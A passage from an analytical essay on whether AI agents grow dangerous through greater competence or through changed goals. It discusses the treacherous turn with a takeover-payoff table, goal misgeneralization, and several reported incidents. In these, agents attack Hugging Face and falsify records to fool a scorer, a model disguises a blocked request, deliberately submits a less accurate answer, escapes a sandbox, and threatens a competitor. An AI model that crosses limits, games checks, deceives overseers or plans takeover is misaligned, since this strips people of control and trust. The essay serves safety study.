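| After training on examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise that Alparslan and colleagues describe came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six answers above the level after preference training, and the rate was back to 38.2% at the next checkpoint. At the eight other checkpoints up to step 450, the rate stayed between 34% and 41%, close to its level after preference training. The later fall they describe is much clearer. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after training on examples to 22.4% at the end, but they did not test that model at the stages in between.

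The paper gives inconsistent p-values for two tests comparing the final 7-billion-parameter model with an earlier version that had been trained on examples. They are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract but 0.009 and 0.02 in the body. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if training had no effect. The discrepancy matters little, because the answers to 13 scenarios stopped being instrumental while the answers to only 3 became instrumental. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

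The judging is a more serious weakness. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average. Agreement reached 88% for the final model but was only 55% at step 200, so the labels are least reliable at the peak. The size of the fall also depends on the scoring. GPT-4o scored each answer between 0 and 1, and Alparslan and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 or higher as instrumental. The share of instrumental answers fell by more than half between the first checkpoint and the last, but the average score fell only from 0.30 to 0.22.

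Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the later checkpoints may have hit this limit more often before they reached a plan. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

The study is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models talk more about deceiving people or evading shutdown. It is weaker evidence about an agent that becomes more competent with the same goal. The benchmark scores text, and whether a model writes about copying itself may not predict whether it would do so given the chance. The scenarios stayed the same, but training may have changed the model's inclinations along with its skill, and Alparslan and colleagues did not measure its skill at each checkpoint. They also point out that solving mathematics and coding problems gives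 a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself.

### When cooperation stops paying

An agent may have a use for power and still behave well as long as an attempt to take it would probably fail. Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for the point when such an agent stops cooperating. His machine that calculates digits of pi is an example.

Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why a weak agent might cooperate. It may gain more from trading with others than it could take by force. It may also want to look friendly so that its programmers don't shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies once the agent can take what it wants and resist its programmers.

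Suppose that, measured by the agent's own final goal, cooperation is worth 100, a successful takeover 1,000, and a failed attempt nothing. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth 1,000*p* on average, so the agent cooperates until *p* exceeds 10% and then attempts a takeover.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Average worth of an attempt | Worth of cooperating | What the agent does |
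|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | Cooperates |
| 9% | 90 | 100 | Cooperates |
| 11% | 110 | 100 | Attempts a takeover |

The agent's visible behavior stays the same as its chances improve ninefold, then changes completely after a slight further improvement. Its final goal is the same in every row.

This makes the treacherous turn harder to anticipate than an untested boundary. At an untested boundary, *t*, the chance that an agent uses a way across once it has found one, could stay the same as competence grew, but in a treacherous turn *t* depends on competence. The agent in the table may have known all along of a way to attempt a takeover but held back because the odds were poor, and its restraint would not last once the odds improved.

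The threshold depends on what the agent could gain or lose. If cooperation were worth 500, the agent would attempt a takeover only once its chance of success exceeded 50%. If its goal also counted the damage from a successful takeover as a loss of 900 or more, it would never do better by attempting one, however competent it became.

Part of the argument assumes the agent wants to protect its goal from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent need not hide its goal from people who might change it. It could still cooperate to trade or to avoid being shut down, and stop cooperating once it no longer needed to.

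Shah takes seriously the possibility that an AI will hold back until it has the power to succeed, and says that safety techniques have to keep working as it gains that power. But he expects researchers to meet many of the underlying problems earlier, such as the difficulty of overseeing a system that knows more than they do, and to make progress on them while they can still recover from mistakes.

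The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection in 2016, quoted on the Alignment Forum. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". On this view, an agent with bad values would probably give itself away while it was still weak, a scenario sometimes called a "sordid stumble".

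The objection is strongest for weak agents, since greater competence makes a complicated lie easier to maintain. Alignment Forum adds that many tasks reward an agent for becoming more capable in general, while few reward it for having exactly the goals people have. Training might therefore produce an agent skilled enough to keep up a pretense before it produces one that doesn't need to pretend. Goertzel's argument also applies only to agents that pretend. An agent that openly trades with people because it profits has no lie to maintain, and it too may stop trading when it can get more by force.

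## How to tell a better-pursued goal from a new one

In the takeover example, the agent turned against people with its final goal unchanged, but someone who saw only its conduct could easily have concluded that it had a new goal. The remedy depends on which happened. Developers can return to an earlier version of the agent if a recent round of training gave it a new goal. But if the agent only became better at pursuing its old goal, the earlier version has that goal too and will become dangerous once it is equally competent.

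### Many goals fit the same behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) notes a key difficulty, that many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every action is then optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behavior.

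Watching the agent in new circumstances can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose a man walks every morning to a corner where a bakery stands next to a church. If the bakery moves, his next walk should show which of the two he wanted. But this assumes he knows about the move and doesn't go to the corner out of habit.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The reward corresponds to the final goal and the planner roughly to competence. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that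 behavior, because a planner could produce the behavior regardless of the reward.

The same proof applies to a change in behavior. Suppose the churn agent sent polite reminders last year and sends guilt-laden messages now. For any goal, even the comfort of its customers, there is one planner that turns it into reminders and another that turns it into guilt-laden messages, so the agent could have kept that goal while its planner changed.

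The opposite account, in which the planner is the same in both years and only the goal has changed, fits the behavior equally well. The planner could always pick the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. This would produce the same behavior, so behavior alone can't rule out either account.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of an agent's behavior doesn't help identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner, which turns the reward into behavior. One of the shortest accounts is that the agent is rewarded for whatever it does, since this adds almost nothing to a description of the behavior itself. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the agent has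 the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst. These results depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

Their solution is to add assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can prove. Chess spectators do this when they assume that a player who gives away his queen has made a mistake. For the question of competence, it helps a lot to assume only that a more competent agent achieves its goal better. Under that assumption, guilt-laden messages can't come from pursuing customers' comfort more competently, because they make customers less comfortable. They could come from pursuing fewer cancellations more competently, provided that cancellations fell.

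### Two cases that greater competence does not explain

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

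The agent's skill and goal were the same in both settings, because it had no further training in between. It had learned to go right, or something close to that, which looked the same as seeking the coin while the coin lay at the end of every level. The agent did much better when coins were placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

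Even the original agent missed the coin less often than it would have with an invisible coin, so it may have learned to value the coin slightly. To judge such cases, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some reward or the output of a device with no goal. Their method needs a prior guess about which rewards are likely and a model of how an agent pursues a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann say assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

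In CoinRun the goal was wrong from the start. Training can also change an agent's behavior well beyond the task it trains on, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved in very different tests, including one where it sabotaged code for AI safety research. Greater skill at passing programming tests might explain the cheating, but not the other misbehavior. The misbehavior spread much less when Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although the model still learned to cheat. So models with similar skill at cheating could behave very differently in other tests.

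### Three tests

An agent that breaks a rule only to accomplish its task should break it more often when doing so helps more. The table compares such an agent with one that pursues the forbidden behavior for its own sake.

| Test | The behavior is a means to the task | The agent wants it for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop when it no longer helps? | Yes | No |
| Does it rise when the permitted route is unavailable? | Yes | Not much |
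| Does it appear outside the task? | No | Yes |

In Langosco and colleagues' game Keys and Chests, an agent kept pursuing a means to its reward after it had stopped being useful. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only wasted time.

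An agent that keeps collecting keys after it has enough may have acquired key collecting as a final goal, or it may be unable to tell that it has enough. So a behavior that stops when it becomes useless is good evidence that it was a means to another goal, while one that continues is weaker evidence of a new goal.

An agent that prefers the permitted route must either give the rules some weight or have something to lose by breaking them. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has to pay an invoice today and the manager who signs transfers is away. If the agent only wants the invoice paid, her absence gives it a reason to get around the bank's check that it didn't have when she was at her desk. An agent that liked moving money without permission would do so whether or not she was there.

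Finding the same behavior in many different tasks is weak evidence that an agent has a new goal, because one behavior can serve many goals (instrumental convergence). The evidence is stronger when the behavior doesn't help with anything that anyone has asked the agent to do.

These tests can show that a behavior is a means to a goal, but not that the goal is unchanged. Suppose training made an agent care more about finishing its work and less about the rules. Like an agent whose goal hadn't changed, it would stop breaking rules when doing so didn't help it finish, and would break more of them when it had no permitted way to finish. To detect the change, someone would have to run the same tests on the agent from before that training, and show it the rule-breaking shortcut in case it hadn't discovered it.

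### Shortcuts in seven office tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to two of these tests. It gave ten language models seven computer tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services were about to slow down for lack of budget. The model could scale the services back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

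The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, three times per model, which makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows how many of the 210 runs in each condition used the shortcut.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with a vague policy | 14 |
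| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential wording | 3 |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut useless but permitted | 1 |
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, official route unavailable | 37 |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the counts for the baseline and the unavailable route. The other counts follow from the differences they report and the total. The policy clearly forbade the shortcut in only 54 of the 86 cases, and 37 of those 54 came from the condition with no official route.

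Making the official route unavailable raised the rate of shortcut use from 1.9% to 17.6%, as one would expect if the shortcut was a means to finishing the task. Still, the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs without the official route. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and noted that finance could sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

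Usefulness also affected how often models took the shortcut. When the shortcut was permitted, its use fell from 17 runs to 1 once it no longer helped, a drop of 7.6 points. The experiment did not test a shortcut that was both useless and forbidden, so the result applies to permitted shortcuts and only suggests why models take forbidden ones. The baseline rate was already so low that such a test would have needed far more runs to show a difference.

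Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. This is a little surprising if the models weigh finishing the task against breaking a rule, because higher stakes should make them more willing to break the rule. Perhaps they respond more to whether they can finish the task than to being told how important it is.

Every run had a task, so the experiment can't show whether the behavior appears without one, but the transcripts give some indirect evidence. An audit supported interpreting the behavior as a shortcut toward the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 78 of those, the model's text connected the shortcut to the task, and in 74 the model had tried the official route first. In 69, the model had opened a document stating the rule before breaking it, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain most cases, though a model can open a document without taking it in.

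Most of the cases came from two models and three tasks, so few models or tasks had a rate near the 5.1% average. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models had a combined rate of 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took the shortcut. Three tasks produced 73 of the cases: taking another team's budget, overriding maintenance controls, and keeping a computer running past its shutdown.

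Differences in competence at the tasks probably don't explain this spread. The models finished 98.9% of the runs in which the official route was open, so nearly all the models could do the work. They probably differed more in how willing they were to take a shortcut, although the experiment didn't separately measure how well each model could find one.

A small follow-up with the two Gemini models supports the view that the shortcut was a means to an end. In three tasks where shortcuts were common, with the official route again unavailable, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts just as much, which suggests that the models gave the rule some weight but didn't always consider it without prompting.

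### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a far more serious case. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must obtain a secret string, called a *flag*, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

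Many of the agents had no permitted way to succeed. In its report on the incident, OpenAI writes that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. One agent recognized that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

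The factor of 47 is partly due to agents with impossible tasks working longer, which gives them more time to discover the messages. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to take part.

By the time of the attack, the agents had already found a way to work out the correct flags without exploiting the intended weakness. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour.

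| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main one was the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more plausible for the many agents that were already confident their task was impossible, since they are unlikely to have expected to find a legitimate solution. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. That score was a proxy objective, and OpenAI wanted to measure their skill.

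The agents attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the scorer never read transcripts, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. One could test their motives by running the same evaluation in a sealed simulation and telling half of the agents how the scorer works. If the agents who were told submitted their flags and stopped, the original attack was a means to a score.

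Something slightly similar happened by chance. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs under test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. This is evidence from only one agent. Overall activity also declined, but many agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down.

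Some agents went beyond their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chances, so that others would learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this. One of the volunteers noted that it would never see the result and called its decision altruistic.

But the sacrifice was often small, because many volunteers believed the scorer would reject their work anyway. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew just before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too great. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to improvised channels. If so, some of the agents' help for each other came from a trained disposition to cooperate and had little to do with skill at the test.

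### Whom the agents deceived

The agents' deception mostly served the score rather than a new, hostile goal. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it in trials. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often considered how to get past automated security checks. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

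This pattern fits deception as a means to the task better than a general wish to deceive. That is only mildly reassuring, because the agents tried to deceive whatever they thought would judge them, and an agent that expected a person to judge it would have the same reason to deceive that person. The agents also made no special effort to be honest with people. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none of them did.

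These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

The *Instrumental Choices* experiment produced milder cases. Gemini 3 Flash took credits without approval and then called this a "finance-approved credit transfer". That claim would have helped the model pass off its work as complete, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches between actions and descriptions don't establish deliberate deception.

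### Persistence as a skill and as a disposition

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This split alone doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because the split also depends on how many agents of each kind were running. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol but trained for persistence and collaboration among agents, so model size doesn't explain any difference in behavior. The extra training may have made the agents more skilled, more stubborn, or both.

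OpenAI's review of that training suggests that the disposition changed. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained control over the computer, changed the timestamp, and received its reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Cheating also rose, and agents increasingly shared data through channels OpenAI had never meant them to use.

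Greater skill could explain some of the rise, because an agent probes more successfully as it improves. But rewarding an agent for crossing a limit also makes it more inclined to cross one again, so the training probably raised both *f*, the chance of finding a way past a limit, and *t*, the chance of using it. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can do serious damage while pursuing a test score, but much weaker evidence that competence alone made them dangerous.

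As with OpenAI's long-running model, it is unclear how much of this persistence was skill and how much was unwillingness to stop. Developers could separate the two by restarting an older model each time it gave up, until it had worked for as long as the newer one. If it then crossed the same limits, it had stayed within them before because it gave up sooner. If it tried and failed, it lacked the skill. If it never tried, it was less willing to cross them.

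Researchers could test whether a newer model's goal has changed by giving a correct report that a task is impossible the same score as a solution, and making sure the model knows this. A model that wants the score and has only become better at long projects should report an impossible task as soon as it recognizes one. A model that keeps working after recognizing it has a disposition to persist that wanting the score doesn't explain.

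### What an unchanged goal can mean for a trained model

As CoinRun showed, holding the training reward constant doesn't settle what a model's goal is. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and give it more time, a memory of past attempts, or better tools. If it then becomes dangerous, training hasn't given it a new goal. This is the clearest case of danger from greater competence alone, but even an unchanged model can behave as if it had different goals in different settings. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could cut a model's tendency to compromise out-of-bounds systems more than a hundredfold. For practical purposes, the agent whose goal has to stay the same is therefore the model together with its instructions.

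Further training may change a model's goal, so developers have to compare the model's choices before and after to tell whether it did. A workable definition is that two versions have the same goal if they make the same choices whenever both understand the options and can carry them out. The two agents in the worked example meet this definition because both chose plan B whenever they found it.

Developers could test real models the same way, by describing the newer version's harmful plan to the older version and giving it the means to carry out the plan in a simulation. If the older version adopts the plan as often as the newer one does, the new conduct probably comes from competence. If the older version declines, training has changed its preferences too. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and it is harder to do now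 that OpenAI has shut that model down and locked away its weights.

The definition assumes that an agent which understands two options picks the one it prefers, an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The older version may misunderstand the plan, and either version may recognize the simulation. The comparison also covers only the choices that somebody thought to include. Two versions might treat another team's budget the same way but differ in whether they would lie about taking it.

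## Whether greater competence also makes an agent safer

Greater competence also prevents harm. A newer version of an agent may avoid accidents that an older version would have caused, and anyone judging its safety has to count the avoided accidents too.

### How skill prevents harm

Greater competence can make an agent safer by reducing its mistakes. A bookkeeping agent may pay the wrong company because it misreads an invoice, a mistake that a better agent would avoid. Some apparent disobedience is also a mistake, such as forgetting an instruction. One of OpenAI's models stayed within bounds for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember its instructions.

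A more competent agent also understands more of what people leave unsaid. The company that told its agent to reduce cancellations never mentioned harassment, but anyone who understood the request would know that harassment was unacceptable. If the agent's final goal is to do what its user wants, better understanding helps it do that, and the designer has less to spell out.

Foresight helps even an agent that cares only a little about damage. In the worked example, plan B brought 12 points of benefit and 112 of damage. An agent that gave the damage 2% of its proper weight rejected B, but only because it foresaw nearly all the damage. If it had foreseen just 50 points, it would have valued B at 12 − 1 = 11 and chosen it over plan A, which it valued at 10.

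Skill can also add good plans to an agent's options. Suppose plan C, such as fixing the product so that customers want to stay, scores 13 on the proxy and is worth 13 to people. An agent that finds C prefers it to B.

| | Chance of finding B | Chance of finding C | Average worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.1% | 0% | 9.9 |
| Middling agent | 90% | 10% | −78.8 |
| Strong agent | 99% | 99% | 11.9 |

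Here the moderately capable agent does the most damage, and further improvement makes the agent safe again. Something similar may explain why models that can solve a programming problem without cheating often cheat less. But further improvement helps only if C scores higher than B. If C scored 11, the strong agent would still choose B whenever it found that option.

Tests of a recent model support part of this case. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, that the model behaved better than two predecessors on more than 100 coding tasks. For example, it consistently read files before editing them and tried out changes before applying them. Anthropic credits the improvement both to changes in training and to the model's "increased capacity for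 discernment", so the tests don't show how much competence contributed.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Understanding what people want prevents harm only if the agent's goal gives their wishes some weight. A salesman may know that a customer can't afford the car, and knowing the customer well may even help him close the sale.

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules that they seemed to understand. When an automated check blocked one from starting a program with extra permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to disguise the request. In another case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem through a forbidden method, and reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate.

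Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and found patterns it associates with rule violation and concealment, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of either. This doesn't prove that the model understood the rules as a person would. Anthropic chose episodes in which the model had misbehaved, and the same patterns might appear when a model considers breaking a rule and decides not to. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that these models broke rules only out of ignorance.

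Other incidents look more like mistakes. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. A more competent agent might have avoided this.

Better understanding also helps a model follow instructions and learn from training. In the coding tests, the final version almost always avoided irreversible actions when Anthropic told it to get approval first. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company responded to the early incidents by adding training tasks that penalized behavior such as gaining extra permissions or destroying things to get past an obstacle. These tasks did not reproduce the settings of the incidents, yet Anthropic saw no comparably severe misbehavior from the final version. The model apparently applied what it had learned to new settings,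 which a less capable model might not have done.

However, this kind of training changes a model's goal, because it changes how much weight the model gives to limits. It shows that a competent agent can learn restraint, but it does not show that agents become more restrained as they grow more competent.

### Runs, rates and severity

Whether a more careful agent does less harm overall depends on how much people use it and how bad its failures are:

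Expected harm = *N* × *r* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of runs, *r* is the rate of harmful acts per run, and *s* is their average severity. Suppose a newer agent does harm a tenth as often per run as its predecessor, but people run it 20 times as much and each harmful act is five times as bad.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Rate of harmful acts | 1% | 0.1% |
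| Average severity | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Expected harm rises tenfold. To keep it level, the rate would have had to fall a hundredfold.

The people who deploy the agent decide how often to run it. The rate depends mainly on the agent, although people also affect it by choosing tasks and putting up barriers. Severity depends on both the agent and the people, because an agent needs skill and access to something valuable to do great damage.

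In this example, expected harm per run falls from $10 to $5. If people had kept to 1,000 runs a year, the newer agent would have halved the total. The increase comes from their decision to use it more, but they probably did so because the agent was more competent.

What the extra runs replace also matters. If the older agent would otherwise have done all 20,000, it would have caused $200,000 of harm, so the newer one prevents half of it. If nobody would otherwise have done the additional work, the harm from it is new, and people have to weigh that harm against what the work is worth.

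The average severity of harmful acts can be very hard to estimate when disasters are rare. If one harmful act in a thousand costs $10 million, it adds $10,000 to the average. But a sample of 20 harmful acts has about a 98% chance of including no such disaster.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview follows similar reasoning without the arithmetic. Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned to that date, meaning roughly that the model's behavior came closest to what the company intended. But Anthropic also says the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. In its risk report, Anthropic rates that risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

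Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide to explain how it can be both more careful and more dangerous. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire him for harder climbs, and he can take them to more dangerous and remote places. His clients may therefore be in greater danger than the novice's.

On the same easy climb, though, the seasoned guide would be safer than a novice. Part of the added danger comes from the climbs people choose, as it came from the additional runs in the calculation. The rest comes from the guide's skill, because a novice could not reach the most dangerous places.

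Anthropic applies this to AI in three ways. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. Its methods are often less intuitive to ordinary users, so people who supervise it casually catch fewer problems. And because it usually works well, people choose to give it more freedom and watch it less closely, so this third risk comes from their choice rather than from a property of the model.

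The measured rates mostly show better conduct. In one simulated test, a model had to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to consult and a tempting destructive option. It failed if it took that option or gave up without looking for a safe solution. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card, gives the earlier models' combined failure rates.

| Model | Destructive or ineffective |
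|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

The rate fell about tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, as in the calculation. Of Mythos Preview's 0.8 points, only 0.3 are destructive actions. The other 0.5 are cases of giving up too easily or otherwise making no progress. The combined rates therefore don't show how much destructive behavior fell.

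Attempts to get around restrictions were less frequent in real use, but the incidents were worse. Anthropic detected such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses during internal use, but it also counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a tester asked the model to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

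Some tests gave less favorable results. An outside partner wrote the first steps of sabotaging AI safety research into a model's record and let the model continue. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage in 3% of cases, an early version of Mythos Preview in 12%, and a later version in 7%. When Mythos Preview continued it, its output failed to match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Neither version of Mythos Preview started any sabotage in the tests without these prewritten steps, so the situation may never arise in practice. Even so, the result fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that all the versions of Mythos Preview it used were lower risk than models such as Opus 4.6 in every assessment of their propensities.

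In another test, Andon Labs, an outside tester, had several models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. It told them all to maximize profits and warned that only the most profitable would stay in operation. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It made a competitor depend on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that its supplier hadn't billed. This looks like the same goal pursued more effectively, but the models were trained differently, so some may have given less weight to fair dealing.

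Anthropic notes that for harm to occur, a model has to attempt something harmful and succeed. It predicts that a much more capable model with similar propensities would pose a higher risk, and concludes that safety measures have to improve faster than before just to keep risk low. Anthropic, a developer itself, thus comes close to saying that competence alone can make a model more dangerous. However, this is a judgment, and the report leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Honest mistakes are the kind of harm that competence does most to prevent, so the report's risk rating can't show whether Mythos Preview would cause more harm overall than its predecessors.

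### Assessments of later models

Anthropic had already described the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, so "very low" is broad enough to cover both the model before the increase and the one after it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rated the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Anthropic thus reported the same pattern in a model that was not among its most capable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties and noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated very low. According to *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 5 as very low but higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview.

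Behavior did not improve steadily over the same period. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was similar to Mythos Preview on most alignment measures and took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Anthropic then rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

In AISI's test of unrequested attacks, Mythos 5 attempted far more attacks than Opus 4.8, despite the two models being described as "comparable", though a shortage of working memory may have limited Opus 4.8's attempts. So models with similar results on a broad set of tests may act very differently when a task is extremely hard and a forbidden route is open.

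In a system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models in cybersecurity up to then. It also mentions its "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Which risks need a new goal

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* also gives three reasons, but one is a change in the goal. It uses the term *egregious misalignment* for a system that strategically deceives its developers and works against them.

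| Why risk rises with capability | Does the goal have to change? |
|---|---|
| Egregious misalignment becomes more likely and harder to detect | Yes |
| People use the system more and give it wider access | No |
| The system is better able to sabotage work, escape control or take power | No |

Redwood Research expects egregious misalignment to become more likely, partly because more capable systems will probably do more reasoning that nobody can read. It also expects more of these systems' capabilities to come from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely. If so, the methods that make a system more competent may also give it a different goal.

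A system can become better at taking power without its goal changing, but this matters only if it already has some reason to take power. Deploying the system more widely can cause harm even without such a reason, because more runs bring more accidents.

Redwood Research gives rough estimates of the total risk if developers made no special effort against hidden misalignment. It expresses each estimate as an equally bad chance of an AI takeover.

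| Systems that can | Equivalent chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI research threefold | 0.25% |
| Speed up AI research tenfold | 5% |
| Fully automate AI research | 25% |

Redwood Research calls these numbers very uncertain, and they combine all three reasons, so they don't show how much risk would remain if goals stayed the same. It expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the total risk becomes large. On that view, much of the later increase in risk would come from greater ability and wider use, though in systems whose goals might already be hostile. It is less confident of this order if people can still read most of a system's reasoning.

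### Steady goals or a hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether highly capable systems will pursue a steady goal at all. They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

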